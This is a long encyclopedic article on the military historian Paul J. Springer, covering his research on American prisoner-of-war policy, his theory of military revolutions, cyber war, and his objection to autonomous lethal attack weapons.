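# Paul J. Springer: from the history of prisoners of war to military robotics

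## Career and research on prisoners of war

Paul J. Springer (born 1975) is an American military historian who writes about prisoners of war, cyber conflict and military robots. He is a professor at the Air Command and Staff College, a US Air Force school for mid-career officers at Maxwell Air Force Base in Alabama. He is also a senior fellow of the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), a think tank in Philadelphia. His main book on robots, *Outsourcing War to Machines*, came out in 2018.

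Springer's views on robots attract attention largely because he teaches officers who may one day command the weapons he argues for limiting. He came to the subject as a historian, not as an engineer or a lawyer. Before his first book on robots, a 2013 handbook, he had spent years studying what American forces do with the enemies they capture. He speaks for himself in all his writing, and his profile at The Conversation, a news site that carries articles by academics, includes a notice that his opinions are not the policy of the US government, the Department of Defense, the Air Force or the college.

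### Education and posts

Springer received his first degree, in psychology, from Texas A&M University in 1997. He earned a master's in history at the University of Northern Iowa, then returned to Texas A&M for a doctorate. Brian McAllister Linn, a historian of the US Army, supervised his dissertation, *American prisoner of war policy and practice* (2006). Springer taught at Texas A&M and at the US Military Academy at West Point before moving to Alabama, where he was teaching leadership and strategy by the summer of 2010.

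The Air Command and Staff College provides the middle stage of the Air Force's professional military education, the schooling that officers receive during their careers. Most of its students are majors with a decade or more of service, and graduates of the resident course earn a master's degree in military operational art and science. Springer works in the department that teaches airpower. According to Air University's *Department of Airpower* (2021), the department's first core course runs from the First World War to Vietnam and the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, and its second runs from 1975 into the near future and includes space and cyber power. Springer has also taught war theory, strategy, command and terrorism. The college's students may go on to command units, as did the department's chair, Lieutenant Colonel Todd Arthur, who led one in Saudi Arabia after graduating.

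Springer was an associate professor in June 2014, when FPRI (2014) announced his fellowship. By 2018 he chaired the college's Department of Research, a post also listed in The Portobello Bookshop's author note, *Paul J Springer*. He later became a full professor, and the faculty list on Air University's *Dean of Education* page still gave that rank in June 2026. He edits two book series for the Naval Institute Press, Transforming War and The History of Military Aviation. In 2014 he was working on cyber warfare, military robotics, the West Point class of 1829, and the founding of colleges in the South after the Civil War. More than a decade later, the college still lists his books on the two nineteenth-century subjects as in progress.

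In 2019 General David Goldfein, then the Air Force's chief of staff, asked Springer to co-author a book on leadership and command. The book seems never to have appeared. The college's June 2026 page still describes it as forthcoming from Air University Press, but the press's catalogue does not list it. *Sharing the Journey* (Goldfein, Springer and Baier, 2020), a separate 70-page book from the same press, collects advice for spouses who volunteer to support the families in a military unit. Its co-author Dawn Goldfein is the general's wife. The general later wrote a book on leadership, *Get Back Up*, with Heather Wilson, a former Secretary of the Air Force.

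### Improvised in every war

For the dissertation, Springer examined American wars from the Revolution to the War on Terror and found much the same sequence in each. The country entered the war without a working plan for captives, and officers made up a system while the fighting went on. Afterwards few people tried to preserve what they had learned, and the officers of the next war started over. Springer wrote in the abstract of *American prisoner of war policy and practice* that the US military was never ready to hold the prisoners it took in any war before the Second World War. In the book that followed, *America's Captives* (2010), Springer explained that this was partly because armies understandably concentrate on beating the enemy in the field and put arrangements for detention second.

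The United States relied on reciprocity, backed by threats, instead of a plan. Each side in a war usually holds some of the other's soldiers. A captor who wants his own men fed has a motive to feed his prisoners, and if he learns that his men are starving, he can threaten to starve the prisoners he holds. This arrangement requires no court or advance preparation, which must have been much of its appeal to an unprepared army. It works only if both sides hold enough prisoners to matter and each cares what happens to its own people.

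Springer judges that the United States generally followed the customs and law of its day, and gave prisoners housing, food and medical care at least as good as captured Americans received. He does not accuse it of cruelty, but commanders often chose the quickest way to hold prisoners, which led to accusations of neglect.

The pattern began with the first captures of the Revolution. During the Canadian campaign of 1775, American commanders took prisoners in British-held forts and sent them to state and local authorities in Pennsylvania, New York and Connecticut. For the next two years, state assemblies and local committees handled prisoners case by case, with little guidance from Congress, according to the American Philosophical Society's *Prisoners of War in the Sol Feinstone Collection*. In the Jack Miller Center's *An interview with Susan Brynne Long*, the historian says Congress had neither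 time nor money for prisoners, so the towns that housed them bore the cost, and local officials let the prisoners take jobs to offset it. The towns got used to the labour and to having a say in what prisoners received.

The central authorities did not step in until 1777, after the battles of Trenton and Princeton had sent many new captives inland. George Washington chose Elias Boudinot, a New Jersey lawyer, as the first Commissary General of Prisoners. In a second interview, the Jack Miller Center's *Complicating the Lived Experience of War with Brynne Long*, Long explains that Washington wanted control over how British prisoners lived so that he would have leverage to relieve Americans in British hands, the same motive Springer identifies. He had to take that control from people who had gained it under the muddled, makeshift system and wanted to keep it. Authority over prisoners became a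 hotly contested issue between early Americans and their governments, according to *The Disagreeable Situation*, a University of Delaware dissertation on how the revolutionaries administered their captives.

Reciprocity was also difficult because the British government considered the Americans rebels, and granting them the rights of prisoners of war would have come close to recognizing the United States as a state. Commanders got around this by making their own agreements, and they exchanged thousands of men, rank for rank. Burrell (2026), in *A Gentleman's Agreement*, finds that the Americans kept relying on such agreements between commanders until the Civil War, when the government adopted a written policy.

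Later research makes the Revolution look harsher than Springer's overall verdict of humane treatment suggests. In *Captives of Liberty*, Jones argues that British abuse of captives, which revolutionary leaders used as propaganda, led ordinary Americans to demand revenge on British soldiers and their German and Native American allies, and that this violence provoked more violence. In this account, reciprocity encouraged abuse instead of restraining it. Springer's claim about method holds up fairly well against Jones's account, but his claim about humane treatment looks weaker for this war than for later ones against foreign armies.

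### The Civil War and the Lieber Code

In 1861 officials in both Washington and Richmond assumed that the practices of the War of 1812 and the war with Mexico would work again. The problem of recognition returned at once, this time with the United States as the established government. Abraham Lincoln's government hesitated to sign an exchange agreement with the Confederacy because a signature might imply that the Confederacy was a country. The two armies agreed to terms in July 1862, including a table of equivalents under which a commanding general was worth sixty privates. The arrangement broke down in 1863, mainly because the Confederacy refused to treat captured Black soldiers as prisoners of war. After that, men who would have gone home within weeks stayed in camps that were not designed for them.

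The Army later estimated that 193,743 Northerners and 214,865 Southerners were captured and confined. More than 30,000 of the Northerners (about 15.5 per cent) and nearly 26,000 of the Southerners (about 12 per cent) died in captivity. The historian William Hesseltine, quoted in The Reconstruction Era's *Civil War Prisons edited by William B. Hesseltine*, thought these figures reasonable but the records behind them inadequate. The worst camp was Andersonville in Georgia. According to *Harsh Confinement*, Lane's (2026) review of W. Fitzhugh Brundage's new history of the war's prisoners, it covered 26.5 acres and held about 33,000 men at its peak, which is more than 1,200 per acre. About 13,000 of its prisoners are buried in its cemetery.

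Before Springer finished his dissertation, the historian Charles W. Sanders Jr. had already argued that the treatment of prisoners was not simply improvised. According to the Publishers Weekly review of *While in the Hands of the Enemy*, deliberate decisions by both governments mattered far more to the prisoners' fate than inexperience or scarce resources. The disagreement bears on Springer's recommendations, because better-prepared officers could have saved lives if the camps were deadly for lack of planning, but would have made little difference if leaders chose the conditions. The two accounts probably fit different years of the war. Neither side had a plan in 1861, but by 1864 the Union was deliberately cutting its prisoners' rations in response to reports of starving Northerners. Springer's emphasis on retaliation allows for such deliberate harm, though "improvised" does not describe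 it well.

Springer returned to the Civil War in *Transforming Civil War Prisons: Lincoln, Lieber, and the Politics of Captivity* (2014), a short book for students written with Glenn Robins of Georgia Southwestern State University. It covers policy, daily life in captivity, war crimes, disease, and the long dispute over how captivity was remembered, in which North and South each defended its own prisons and honoured its own captives. The college and FPRI both list the subtitle as *Lincoln, Lieber, and the Laws of War* instead.

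The Lieber of the title is Francis Lieber, a Prussian-born jurist who drafted General Orders 100, the rules of conduct that Lincoln issued to the Union army in April 1863. Commonly known as the Lieber Code, it has 157 articles, several of which deal with problems that earlier American commanders had settled by private agreement. Article 56 forbids punishing a prisoner merely for being an enemy or taking revenge on him through cruel imprisonment or lack of food. Article 76 entitles prisoners to plain and wholesome food "whenever practicable". Under Article 152, a government that applies the rules of regular war to rebels does not thereby recognize the rebels' government. The question of recognition had been the main obstacle in 1776 and again in 1861.

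The code also authorized retaliation in writing, since Article 59 kept all prisoners of war liable to it. The code protected few of the prisoners it described. The Confederacy, which did not accept it, opened Andersonville ten months after Lincoln issued it. The code had more influence later, through the international agreements that borrowed from it, including the Geneva Conventions. Since 1929, however, the Geneva rules on prisoners have forbidden reprisals against them. Springer found that American policy relied on two supports "in every war", and one of them, the threat of retaliation, is something the United States could not lawfully have carried out against its prisoners for almost a century.

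### Handing prisoners to allies

*America's Captives* traces the history of prisoners of war through nine periods, from the Revolution to Iraq and Afghanistan. Its publisher, the University Press of Kansas, called it the first comprehensive study of the subject in more than half a century. In *POWs in American Military History*, an episode of the US Army War College's War Room podcast, a historian of the Revolution blamed nineteenth-century nationalism for the neglect. Soldiers were supposed to give everything for the nation, the historian said, so writers left out prisoners because they had surrendered.

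The United States still partly improvised its handling of prisoners in the Second World War, when it held more of them than ever before. Smart (2012), in *We Have Improvised*, used the papers of the Anglo-American joint military command to study the alliance. The two countries began with informal and generous arrangements over prisoners, but their policies diverged as public concern at home pushed American policy-makers to look after their own interests. Springer adds that the United States treated Japanese prisoners less well than Germans and Italians.

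According to Springer, the United States increasingly tried after 1945 to hand prisoner operations to allied forces so as to keep American troops for the front. American units turned captives over to the South Vietnamese in the Vietnam War and to Saudi Arabia in the Gulf War of 1991. Under the Third Geneva Convention of 1949, however, a state that transfers prisoners keeps some legal responsibility for them. It may transfer them only to a power that is willing and able to apply the convention, and if that power fails in some important respect, the first state must correct the problem or ask for the prisoners back.

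The publisher's summary of the book links this outsourcing to the scandals of the War on Terror but does not explain how, and the guards who abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq were American soldiers, not allies. The link is more plausibly a loss of skill, since an army that has spent decades handing its prisoners to others has few people who know how to keep them. That would fit Springer's general argument. It would also explain why a force whose treatment of prisoners the Red Cross had judged exemplary after the 1991 war did so badly twelve years later. Springer recommends making the handling of prisoners a standard part of military education, and he was by then teaching at a college that could have adopted the idea.

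There may be a link here with his 2018 book on robots, whose title again uses the word "outsource." In both cases, a military hands over a task to spare its own people. This parallel is only an interpretation of the two books, and Springer has not given it as his reason for taking up robotics.

In a short notice on a library's history blog, a reviewer called *America's Captives* (2010) well documented and identified the Revolution and the Civil War as central to its argument, because in both wars one side feared that granting rights to prisoners would legitimise a rebel state. The reviewer saw the same difficulty in the treatment of fighters today who belong to no state. The reviewer found neither Springer's book nor Robert Doyle's survey of the same year an easy or popular read, but recommended both to scholars and students. Doyle's conclusions are close to Springer's. According to Publishers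 Weekly, Doyle found that uniformed foreign soldiers were mostly treated humanely and that prisoners fared worse when Americans fought Americans. The agreement between two independent surveys gives some support to their general verdict, though that verdict holds less well for wars among Americans.

### Who counts as a prisoner of war

The laws of war are the treaties and customs that govern how wars are fought and how captives and civilians are treated. Under these laws, the treatment of a captured fighter depends largely on whether the fighter is a lawful combatant, meaning someone who meets the legal conditions for taking part in war. A captor must hold a lawful combatant as a prisoner of war. The captor may try a prisoner of war for war crimes or other offences, but not for having fought, as the Lieber Institute's *Russia's Trial of Australian Oscar Jenkins* explains in discussing an Australian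 whom Russia captured in Ukraine and prosecuted as a mercenary. Killing an enemy soldier in battle is therefore no crime for a lawful combatant, but it may be murder under ordinary law for someone without that status.

Members of a state's regular armed forces normally qualify. Militias and volunteer corps can qualify too, the Belgian Red Cross' *What is a prisoner of war?* notes, if they belong to a party to the conflict and meet certain conditions. There are four, which the Hague rules of 1899 and 1907 set out and the Third Geneva Convention repeats:

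- a commander who is responsible for subordinates leads the group;
- its members wear a fixed, distinctive sign that others can recognise at a distance;
- they carry their arms openly;
- they conduct their operations in accordance with the laws and customs of war.

The second and third conditions protect civilians, because an enemy who can recognize fighters has less reason to suspect everyone else. The first and fourth make the group answerable, because an identifiable person gives the orders and can be punished for them. Lawyers still disagree about whether a state's regular soldiers must also meet all four conditions or whether membership of the armed forces is enough.

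The dispute became urgent in February 2002, when President George W. Bush decided that captured Taliban fighters were unlawful combatants and that members of al-Qaeda, which was not a state, could not be prisoners of war. The detainees at Guantánamo Bay therefore fell outside the prisoner-of-war system, whose history Springer was then writing. In *America's Captives* he treats the War on Terror as a clear departure from earlier American practice. But the reasoning behind it had precedents, since Britain in 1776 and the Union in 1861 had also at first doubted that their captives were entitled to prisoner-of-war status.

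Springer continued to write about prisoners of war after he turned to military robotics. In *States that fail to treat prisoners of war justly risk further bloodshed*, Springer (2023) discussed the war between Russia and Ukraine. Each side had by then taken thousands of prisoners, and exchanges had returned hundreds. He set out a captor's duties under the Geneva Conventions, starting with moving prisoners away from the fighting and giving them adequate shelter and food, and acknowledged that this is hard to do for thousands of people during a war. Reciprocity has not protected Ukrainian prisoners, although in theory the conditions for it were good, since two regular armies each held many of the other's soldiers. Georgetown Law's *Rules of Detention* (2026) cites a finding by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe that the abuse of Ukrainian prisoners, including torture and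 executions, was widespread and systemic.

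## Why he calls robots and cyber war a military revolution

Springer explains how he came to write about robots in the preface to *Outsourcing War to Machines* (ABC-CLIO). He taught at West Point from 2006 to 2009, and most of his cadets went to a war zone within a year of graduating. Too many did not come home. He writes that this weighed on him and no doubt drove him to accept the post in Alabama. When he told Brian Linn, his former supervisor, about the move, Linn said he had better "start examining some topics that the Air Force cares about." Prisoners of war were an Army subject, so Springer began publishing on new forms of warfare alongside his work on the nineteenth-century Army.

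### The handbooks and the lectures

His first book on the new subjects, *Military Robots and Drones* (Springer, 2013), is a reference work for students and general readers. It combines a history of robots with a chapter on controversies, a survey of military robotics around the world, and data on eighteen machines, including the Predator and Reaper. Most people call these remotely piloted aircraft drones, a word Springer dislikes because it suggests a mindless machine. In a review with the same title as the book, the librarian Anita Slack notes that his history of the idea of robots begins with Homer, and finds him fair on the ethics of machines that kill.

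*Cyber Warfare: A Reference Handbook* followed in 2015 with much the same structure, including a history, a chapter of disputed questions, profiles, documents and short essays by other specialists. Library Journal's review, *Cyber Warfare*, predicted that the book would age slowly because it focused on history rather than particular technologies. It still needed updating within a decade, and the second edition, *Cyber Warfare* (Springer, 2024), added sections on Ukraine, non-state groups and the danger of escalation.

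Springer made the argument that connects the two handbooks in an April 2014 lecture, "Thinking about Military History in an Age of Drones, Hackers, and IEDs" (IEDs are improvised explosive devices, such as roadside bombs). He gave it at a weekend course for history teachers that the Foreign Policy Research Institute helped to sponsor, and the institute published a written version under the same title in 2015. He spoke on the subject again in September 2015 to a paying audience at a Philadelphia museum, and in 2016 he gave two more lectures, one on cyber war and one on military revolutions in general.

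### What he means by a revolution

Springer calls robots and cyber weapons a revolution in military affairs, or RMA. On the lecture slides in *Thinking about Military History in an Age of Drones, Hackers, and IEDs*, he defines an RMA as an innovation in technology, doctrine or strategy that "fundamentally alters warfare so as to render previous conventions of warfare obsolete."

Springer puts the name of Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who headed the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, beneath the definition. Ogarkov warned that accurate long-range conventional weapons, linked to sensors and computers that could find targets, would soon do what had previously required nuclear weapons. Soviet writers called this a military-technical revolution. Pentagon analysts took up the idea, and by the early 1990s they preferred the phrase "revolution in military affairs" because they thought new organisations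 and doctrine mattered as much as the equipment.

Ogarkov had one particular change in mind, but Springer applies the term to changes centuries apart, not all of which began with a machine. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Revolutions in Military Affairs* (2016), his examples in that year's lecture included Napoleon, who used nationalism to raise enormous armies, and Grant, who fought the Civil War with technology that had made his tactical training obsolete.

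Springer's definition of a military revolution is somewhat loose. On the slide, a single innovation can be enough, but in the essay he describes a revolution as the sum of changes in technology, doctrine and strategy. Robots meet the slide's standard more easily, because the machines are clearly new. Showing that armies have reorganised around them takes much more evidence.

Springer thinks that military revolutions follow a rough sequence. The first states to adapt gain a decisive advantage. Other states then see their mistake and hurry to copy them, and power shifts again. Adapting first can cost more than it is worth, and the lead may be temporary, but he writes that going last is "almost always a recipe for disaster."

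### Nine sieges

His main historical example is gunpowder, which reached Europe in the thirteenth century. Early guns were heavy, slow and inaccurate, and they often failed in bad weather. But once artillery improved, the high walls of medieval castles could not withstand it. Springer illustrates the change with the lengths of nine sieges in three periods. The table gives his figures, with an average for each period.

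| Period | Sieges | Average |
|---|---|---|
| High Middle Ages | Calais 1346–47 (12 months), Cherbourg 1418 (7 months), Rouen 1418–19 (6 months) | Just over 8 months |
| Late Middle Ages, after artillery improved | Harfleur 1449 (17 days), Bayeux 1450 (16 days), Blaye 1451 (5 days) | Just under 13 days |
| Early modern period, after fortresses changed | Haarlem 1572–73 (7 months), Leiden 1573–74 (12 months), Breda 1624 (9 months) | Just over 9 months |

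On these figures, better guns made sieges about twenty times shorter, and defenders then brought them back to their original length with a new type of fortress, the *trace italienne*. Its builders replaced high stone walls with low, thick ones backed by earth, which absorbed cannon fire. They also added angled bastions from which the garrison could shoot along every face of the wall.

The counter-measure cancelled the attackers' advantage but did not bring back the old kind of war. Nobody returned to building high-walled castles, and a town that wanted to survive had to pay for far more elaborate defences. This is what Springer means when he calls the change permanent and the advantage temporary. A temporary advantage could still last a long time, and a state could easily disappear before it ended. Springer's second and third groups of sieges are 120 years apart, so his figures don't show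 when the attackers lost their lead.

Nine chosen sieges can illustrate this pattern but are not enough to establish it. Henry V took Harfleur in about five weeks in 1415, and including that siege in the first group would make the contrast less clear. Other causes also mattered. Bayeux surrendered a month after the French had destroyed the English field army in Normandy, so its garrison had little hope of rescue however good its walls were.

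The last group is the weakest. Haarlem held out for seven months behind old walls in poor repair. The Spanish tried to starve Leiden instead of battering it, and the twelve months counted for that siege include about two in the spring of 1574 when they left to fight an army elsewhere. The siege ended when the Dutch flooded the countryside and sent in a relief fleet. Leiden is therefore a poor test of whether a fortress could resist cannon, though many historians accept the general pattern on much broader evidence.

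### From gunpowder to robots

Springer thinks a military revolution takes time, and he traces robots back about a century. American engineers designed an unmanned flying bomb, the Kettering Bug, during the First World War. It had a range of fifty miles and rarely came down within a mile of its target. Germany fired its V-1 flying bombs at Britain in the Second World War. During the Vietnam War the United States sent camera-carrying drones over China. Chinese forces shot some down but had no captured pilots to display. The Predator entered service in 1995 as a surveillance aircraft, and in 2001 the American military tried firing missiles from it.

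The essay describes the spread of these machines as a response to roadside bombs in Iraq. Insurgents who could not win a direct fight with American troops planted bombs instead. The Americans brought in stronger vehicles, jammed the detonation signals and cleared debris that could conceal a device. The insurgents then began hiding bombs in corpses and in cars whose drivers did not know about them. As casualties rose and public support fell, Springer writes, the obvious solution was to substitute machines for people. This probably explains the demand for more robots better than it explains their origin, since by his own dates the Predator carried missiles two years before the invasion of Iraq.

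Springer expects robots to change how governments decide whether to go to war, as well as how they fight. Some enthusiasts hope that the first countries to build the machines will lock in their power, but he thinks this very unlikely because the cost of entry is so low. He also rejects their hope that robots will fight robots and the losing side will then give in. Early theorists of air power, such as Giulio Douhet and Billy Mitchell, made a similar prediction about fleets of aircraft, and the bombing of German and Japanese cities did not bear it out. Springer expects a country that ran out of machines to fight on, and the winner's machines to then attack its people.

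Springer thought the United States, as the leading developer of these weapons, had a unique chance to set limits on them, above all by leading an effort to ban lethal robots that act on their own. He draws on the aftermath of the Thirty Years' War, when thinkers such as Hugo Grotius argued for restraints on conduct in war, and writes that nations could create such limits only in peacetime. The history does not quite support this, since Grotius published his book in 1625, during that war, and Lincoln issued the Lieber Code during the American Civil War. Springer's case for American leadership has also weakened since 2015, because it depends on the United States being well ahead, and other armies now build and use armed drones in great numbers.

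He has not softened the main claim. In *AI on the Battlefield*, a US Army War College podcast, Springer and Whitt (2020) discussed whether existing legal and moral rules could cope with autonomous machines. Springer disagreed with people who think they can, because he saw the machines as a revolution in military affairs to which "the old paradigms don't apply."

### What counts as cyber war

Springer's argument about cyber war depends on what the term covers. *Cyber War* (2016), the Foreign Policy Research Institute's notice for one of that year's lectures, distinguishes what computer attacks might do in conflicts between states from cyber crime, espionage and terrorism. Springer returned to the distinction in his introduction to a 2020 ABC-CLIO reference work. He wrote that people often group crime, espionage, sabotage and terrorism together as "cyber warfare", but governments organise and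 conduct wars.

On that basis, cyber war differs from crime and spying in who acts and for what purpose, though the technique may be identical. A thief breaks into a network for money, a spy breaks in for secrets, and a terrorist group may use the internet to find recruits. A cyber attack becomes war when a government uses it as part of an armed conflict with another state. One of Springer's examples is the 2007 Israeli air strike that destroyed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. By his account, a cyber attack had kept the aircraft off Syrian radar screens.

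His other main example, Stuxnet, is harder to classify. This malicious program made centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz spin at damaging speeds until many of them broke. Springer argues that only an advanced state could have written it and names the United States and Israel as the most likely candidates, but no government has formally claimed it. Neither country was openly at war with Iran, so Stuxnet looks more like sabotage by a state than war. Classifying such an attack requires first finding out who was responsible.

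Springer expects cyber war to blur the line between soldiers and civilians. Armies and civilians depend on many of the same networks, and the countries that rely on them most are the most exposed.

Cyber war is a more doubtful case of a military revolution than robotics. Springer acknowledged in 2015 and again in 2020 that no cyber attack had directly killed anyone, and the first question in his handbook's chapter on controversies is whether cyber war is possible at all. The war in Ukraine has not settled the matter in his favour. The historian Kaushik Roy, reviewing a recent book on military AI in StrategyPage's *Book Review*, observes that cyber attacks have disrupted both sides but that a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" has yet to occur.

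### Gray's cautions and the drones over Ukraine

The strategist Colin Gray questioned claims of a military revolution in 1996, when the supposed revolution was the American use of satellites and guided weapons against Iraq. Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, considers how well his doubts have held up. Springer would accept several of them. Gray expected enemies to adapt to whatever had recently worked and technology to spread, especially when it came from commercial firms. This is close to Springer's view that an early lead rarely lasts.

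Springer and Gray disagree about how deep the change goes. Gray held that a military revolution may alter the character of war, meaning the way people fight, but not its nature as an act of force to compel an enemy. Springer says that robots alter both. Some of this disagreement is about terms, since Gray would call much of what Springer describes as a change in the nature of warfare a change in its character. Gray's warning that older weapons persist alongside new ones is a more serious difficulty, because Springer's definition requires something to become obsolete. Gray also distrusted historical analogies, and the nine sieges illustrate why.

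Drones have done great damage in Ukraine. Wirtz quotes figures from Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. They wrote in 2024 that a simple drone, steered by a pilot who sees through its camera, can cost $500, that ten can immobilise a $10 million Russian tank, and that drones had destroyed two-thirds of the Russian tanks lost in the war. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to destroy long-range bombers that Russia could not replace. The same month Israeli special forces launched drones from inside Iran against its air defences. Wirtz attributes both successes more to ingenuity and daring than to the drones.

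Drones have not replaced older weapons. Wirtz cites research from early 2025 by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, who found that drones were more effective when artillery fired alongside them. The shells disrupted electronic warfare, crippled air defences and forced infantry to take cover. Both armies have also been quick to adopt counter-measures. They jam the radio links that drones depend on, and have responded to jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which it cannot affect. Wirtz can imagine a well-equipped force of tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft breaking through before drones had much effect, and he thinks it is probably too early to draw general conclusions.

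Whether robots have brought a military revolution depends largely on how strictly one reads "obsolete". Wirtz quotes Michael Vickers and Robert Martinage's definition, in which a revolution makes existing means of war "obsolete or subordinate". Drones in Ukraine come close to meeting that definition. They do not meet Springer's if it refers to weapons, since both sides still want tanks and guns. But he wrote of "conventions", and the practice of massing armoured vehicles in the open within reach of enemy drones may well be finished. On this reading his claim about robots is plausible, though the change is less dramatic than the end of the castle.

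### King on human judgement

Anthony King, a professor of war studies at the University of Exeter, doubts that machines will soon take over the fighting. In *AI, Automation, and War* (2025) he argues that armed forces use AI mainly to assist human judgement and seldom to replace it. Software can combine data from many sensors faster than any staff and give a commander a list of targets with a suitable weapon for each. The commander still has to weigh the political consequences of a strike and persuade superiors and diplomats to accept it. An enemy can also corrupt the data. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* lists the cases behind this argument, including Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, and the Israeli targeting systems Gospel and Lavender. King finds that people control the process in each case, although AI has made it faster and larger.

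King's argument weakens Springer's case less than it first appears to. A person flies a remotely piloted aircraft, so robots could transform warfare without making any decisions of their own, and King compares the likely effect of AI to that of gunpowder. They differ over what comes next. Springer expects some country to field machines that choose whom to kill, and rivals to copy them. King confines himself to recent practice and the near future, and he uses David Hume's scepticism about prediction to warn against extending present trends. His caution is sensible, but AI has improved so quickly since he wrote that his account of the software's limits is becoming outdated faster than his account of the role of commanders.

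King's evidence supports Springer on one point, his prediction that the line between soldier and civilian would blur. King shows that armed forces cannot run these systems without private technology companies, whose civilian staff now work closely with the military in wartime and whose legal position is precarious. Springer made the prediction mainly because he saw civilian networks as targets, but in Ukraine civilians have also become part of how the army fights.

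King also finds that the new technology has slowed the war. Drones and other sensors make it hard for even a small unit to move unseen, so troops advance only after a long struggle to destroy the enemy's means of watching them. Roy, summarising the book, compares the fighting at Bakhmut in 2022 and 2023 to Verdun and Stalingrad. In Springer's example, gunpowder first gave attackers a great advantage, and defenders took generations to recover. The attackers at Bakhmut, by contrast, needed about ten months to take the city, longer than the English needed at Cherbourg in 1418.

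## Which autonomous weapons he objects to, and why

Springer believes that robots have permanently changed warfare, but he does not object to most of them. In *Outsourcing War to Machines*, Springer (2018) argues that robots are already eroding standards of conduct in war, and that governments should restrict their development while they still can. He explained more precisely which machines worry him in a 2019 article and a 2020 podcast.

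### What he means by autonomy

In *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2019), Springer defined autonomy as a machine's ability to decide how to act from what it senses, without further human input. Autonomy comes in degrees, since a designer can limit a machine to a few responses or make it wait for a very specific trigger. In theory, a machine could respond to its surroundings in any way it judged best, but Springer wrote that nobody had yet built such a machine.

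An unsigned comment on the web page for Springer and Whitt's podcast suggests that a mine would be autonomous if it chose among several possible actions. A traditional land mine is merely automatic by this standard, because it explodes whenever something heavy enough presses on it.

For the degrees in between, Springer uses a ten-step scale by Kenzo Nonami and four colleagues. The scale measures how independently a machine acts, whatever its job, so no level marks the point where killing begins. Springer judges that a machine could make lethal decisions on its own from level three. He writes that a machine at level five or above would probably not react as a person would, because it perceives the situation differently and has no emotions.

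That is low on the scale, so a weapon does not have to be sophisticated to kill without human input. It also makes the phrase "fully autonomous" rather unclear. In the podcast, Springer applies the phrase to any weapon that can choose when, where and how to use lethal force, which is a much lower standard than unlimited freedom of action. His objection makes sense only by that lower standard, because no one has built a weapon with unlimited freedom of action.

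### The dark triad

Speaking with Whitt, Springer said he worries about weapons that are fully autonomous, lethal and meant for attack. He calls this combination the "dark triad", and he is comfortable with a machine that has only two of the three features. The table applies this rule to his examples and, for comparison, to the Reaper.

| System | Autonomous | Lethal | For attack | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
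| Global Hawk, a surveillance aircraft | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patriot air-defence missiles, in autonomous mode | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence | Yes | Barely | No | Yes |
| LOCAAS, a tank-hunting munition | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The Global Hawk is an easy case because it carries no weapons. Springer says it flies itself, and it does steer itself, but crews on the ground plan and supervise its missions. Iron Dome is nearly as easy a case because it intercepts unmanned rockets, and only those it predicts are likely to hit populated areas.

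Patriot is a better test because it can shoot down aircraft with crews. Springer accepts its autonomous mode, and the rapid-fire guns that protect ships and bases, because people cannot react quickly enough to stop a missile. But during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries mistook a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Springer's exemption for defensive weapons therefore rests on necessity rather than safety.

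Only LOCAAS, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System of the 1990s, has all three features. It searched for Soviet-designed vehicles and, by Springer's account, fired several shots before crashing into a final target. It could not keep track of what it had already hit, so it kept striking the same targets. The United States never fielded it.

Springer thinks engineers could now solve that problem by having machines share information. He says that about a hundred robots could map a city the size of Chicago in a week with three instructions: move around and report what you see, stay away from other robots, and keep moving, backtracking if trapped. No central controller would have to assign them streets.

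He thinks armed forces want autonomy the least of the three features, because they like to control their own operations. He still expects them to adopt it for its tactical advantages. Springer adds a more humane motive in the 2019 article. He writes that crews of remotely piloted aircraft suffer post-traumatic stress at about the same rate as troops in combat, and he expects some officials to respond by handing more of the work to the machine.

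### Attack or defence?

The rule is harder to apply to a loitering munition, a small flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target. An invaded country might launch a swarm of them over its own territory to find and destroy enemy vehicles. If "attack" refers to the purpose of the war, the rule allows these weapons, because the country is defending itself. But nearly every government claims to be fighting in self-defense, so the rule would forbid very little.

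If "attack" refers to what the machine does, the rule forbids them. Springer's wording favours this reading, since he says he gets nervous once a machine can "go seek targets and kill them without human input." A Patriot battery waits for something to fly towards it, but a loitering munition has to search for its target among everything on the ground. This reading is also more useful, because it is easier to check what a machine does than to judge who started a war.

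However, it would require the invaded country to give up a weapon that keeps working when the enemy jams its pilots' radio links. The country could still use a drone that follows a tank after a person has picked it out, because that person has already decided to kill.

Springer's rule also doesn't account for how narrowly designers have limited a weapon's targets. The Israeli Harpy circles until it detects an air-defence radar and then dives on it. It hunts, so it has all three features, and the rule treats it like a machine that hunts human beings. Most people would find the Harpy less alarming, since it can home in only on a transmitter and few civilians stand next to a military radar.

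### Who answers for a wrongful death

Springer's main reason for the rule is accountability. Nobody can punish a machine for a mistake, and a commander may not be answerable for a robot's actions as he would be for a soldier's. Nobody can make up for a wrongful death, either. Springer concludes that a person should make the final decision to kill.

A rifle, like an autonomous weapon, cannot be punished, but the person who fired it can stand trial. The problem arises when a machine makes a decision that used to belong to someone a court could punish.

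The argument therefore depends heavily on the point about commanders, which Springer raises only as a doubt. Under the laws of war, commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and did nothing. This doctrine does not fit robots, which cannot commit crimes because they have no criminal intent. Commanders who send out a machine knowing that it cannot tell civilians from soldiers still commit an offence themselves. The gap in accountability arises when a commander had good reason to trust the machine and it killed the wrong people anyway. Courts seldom punish soldiers for honest mistakes, so this gap is narrower than Springer suggests, but a soldier can at least be questioned and disciplined.

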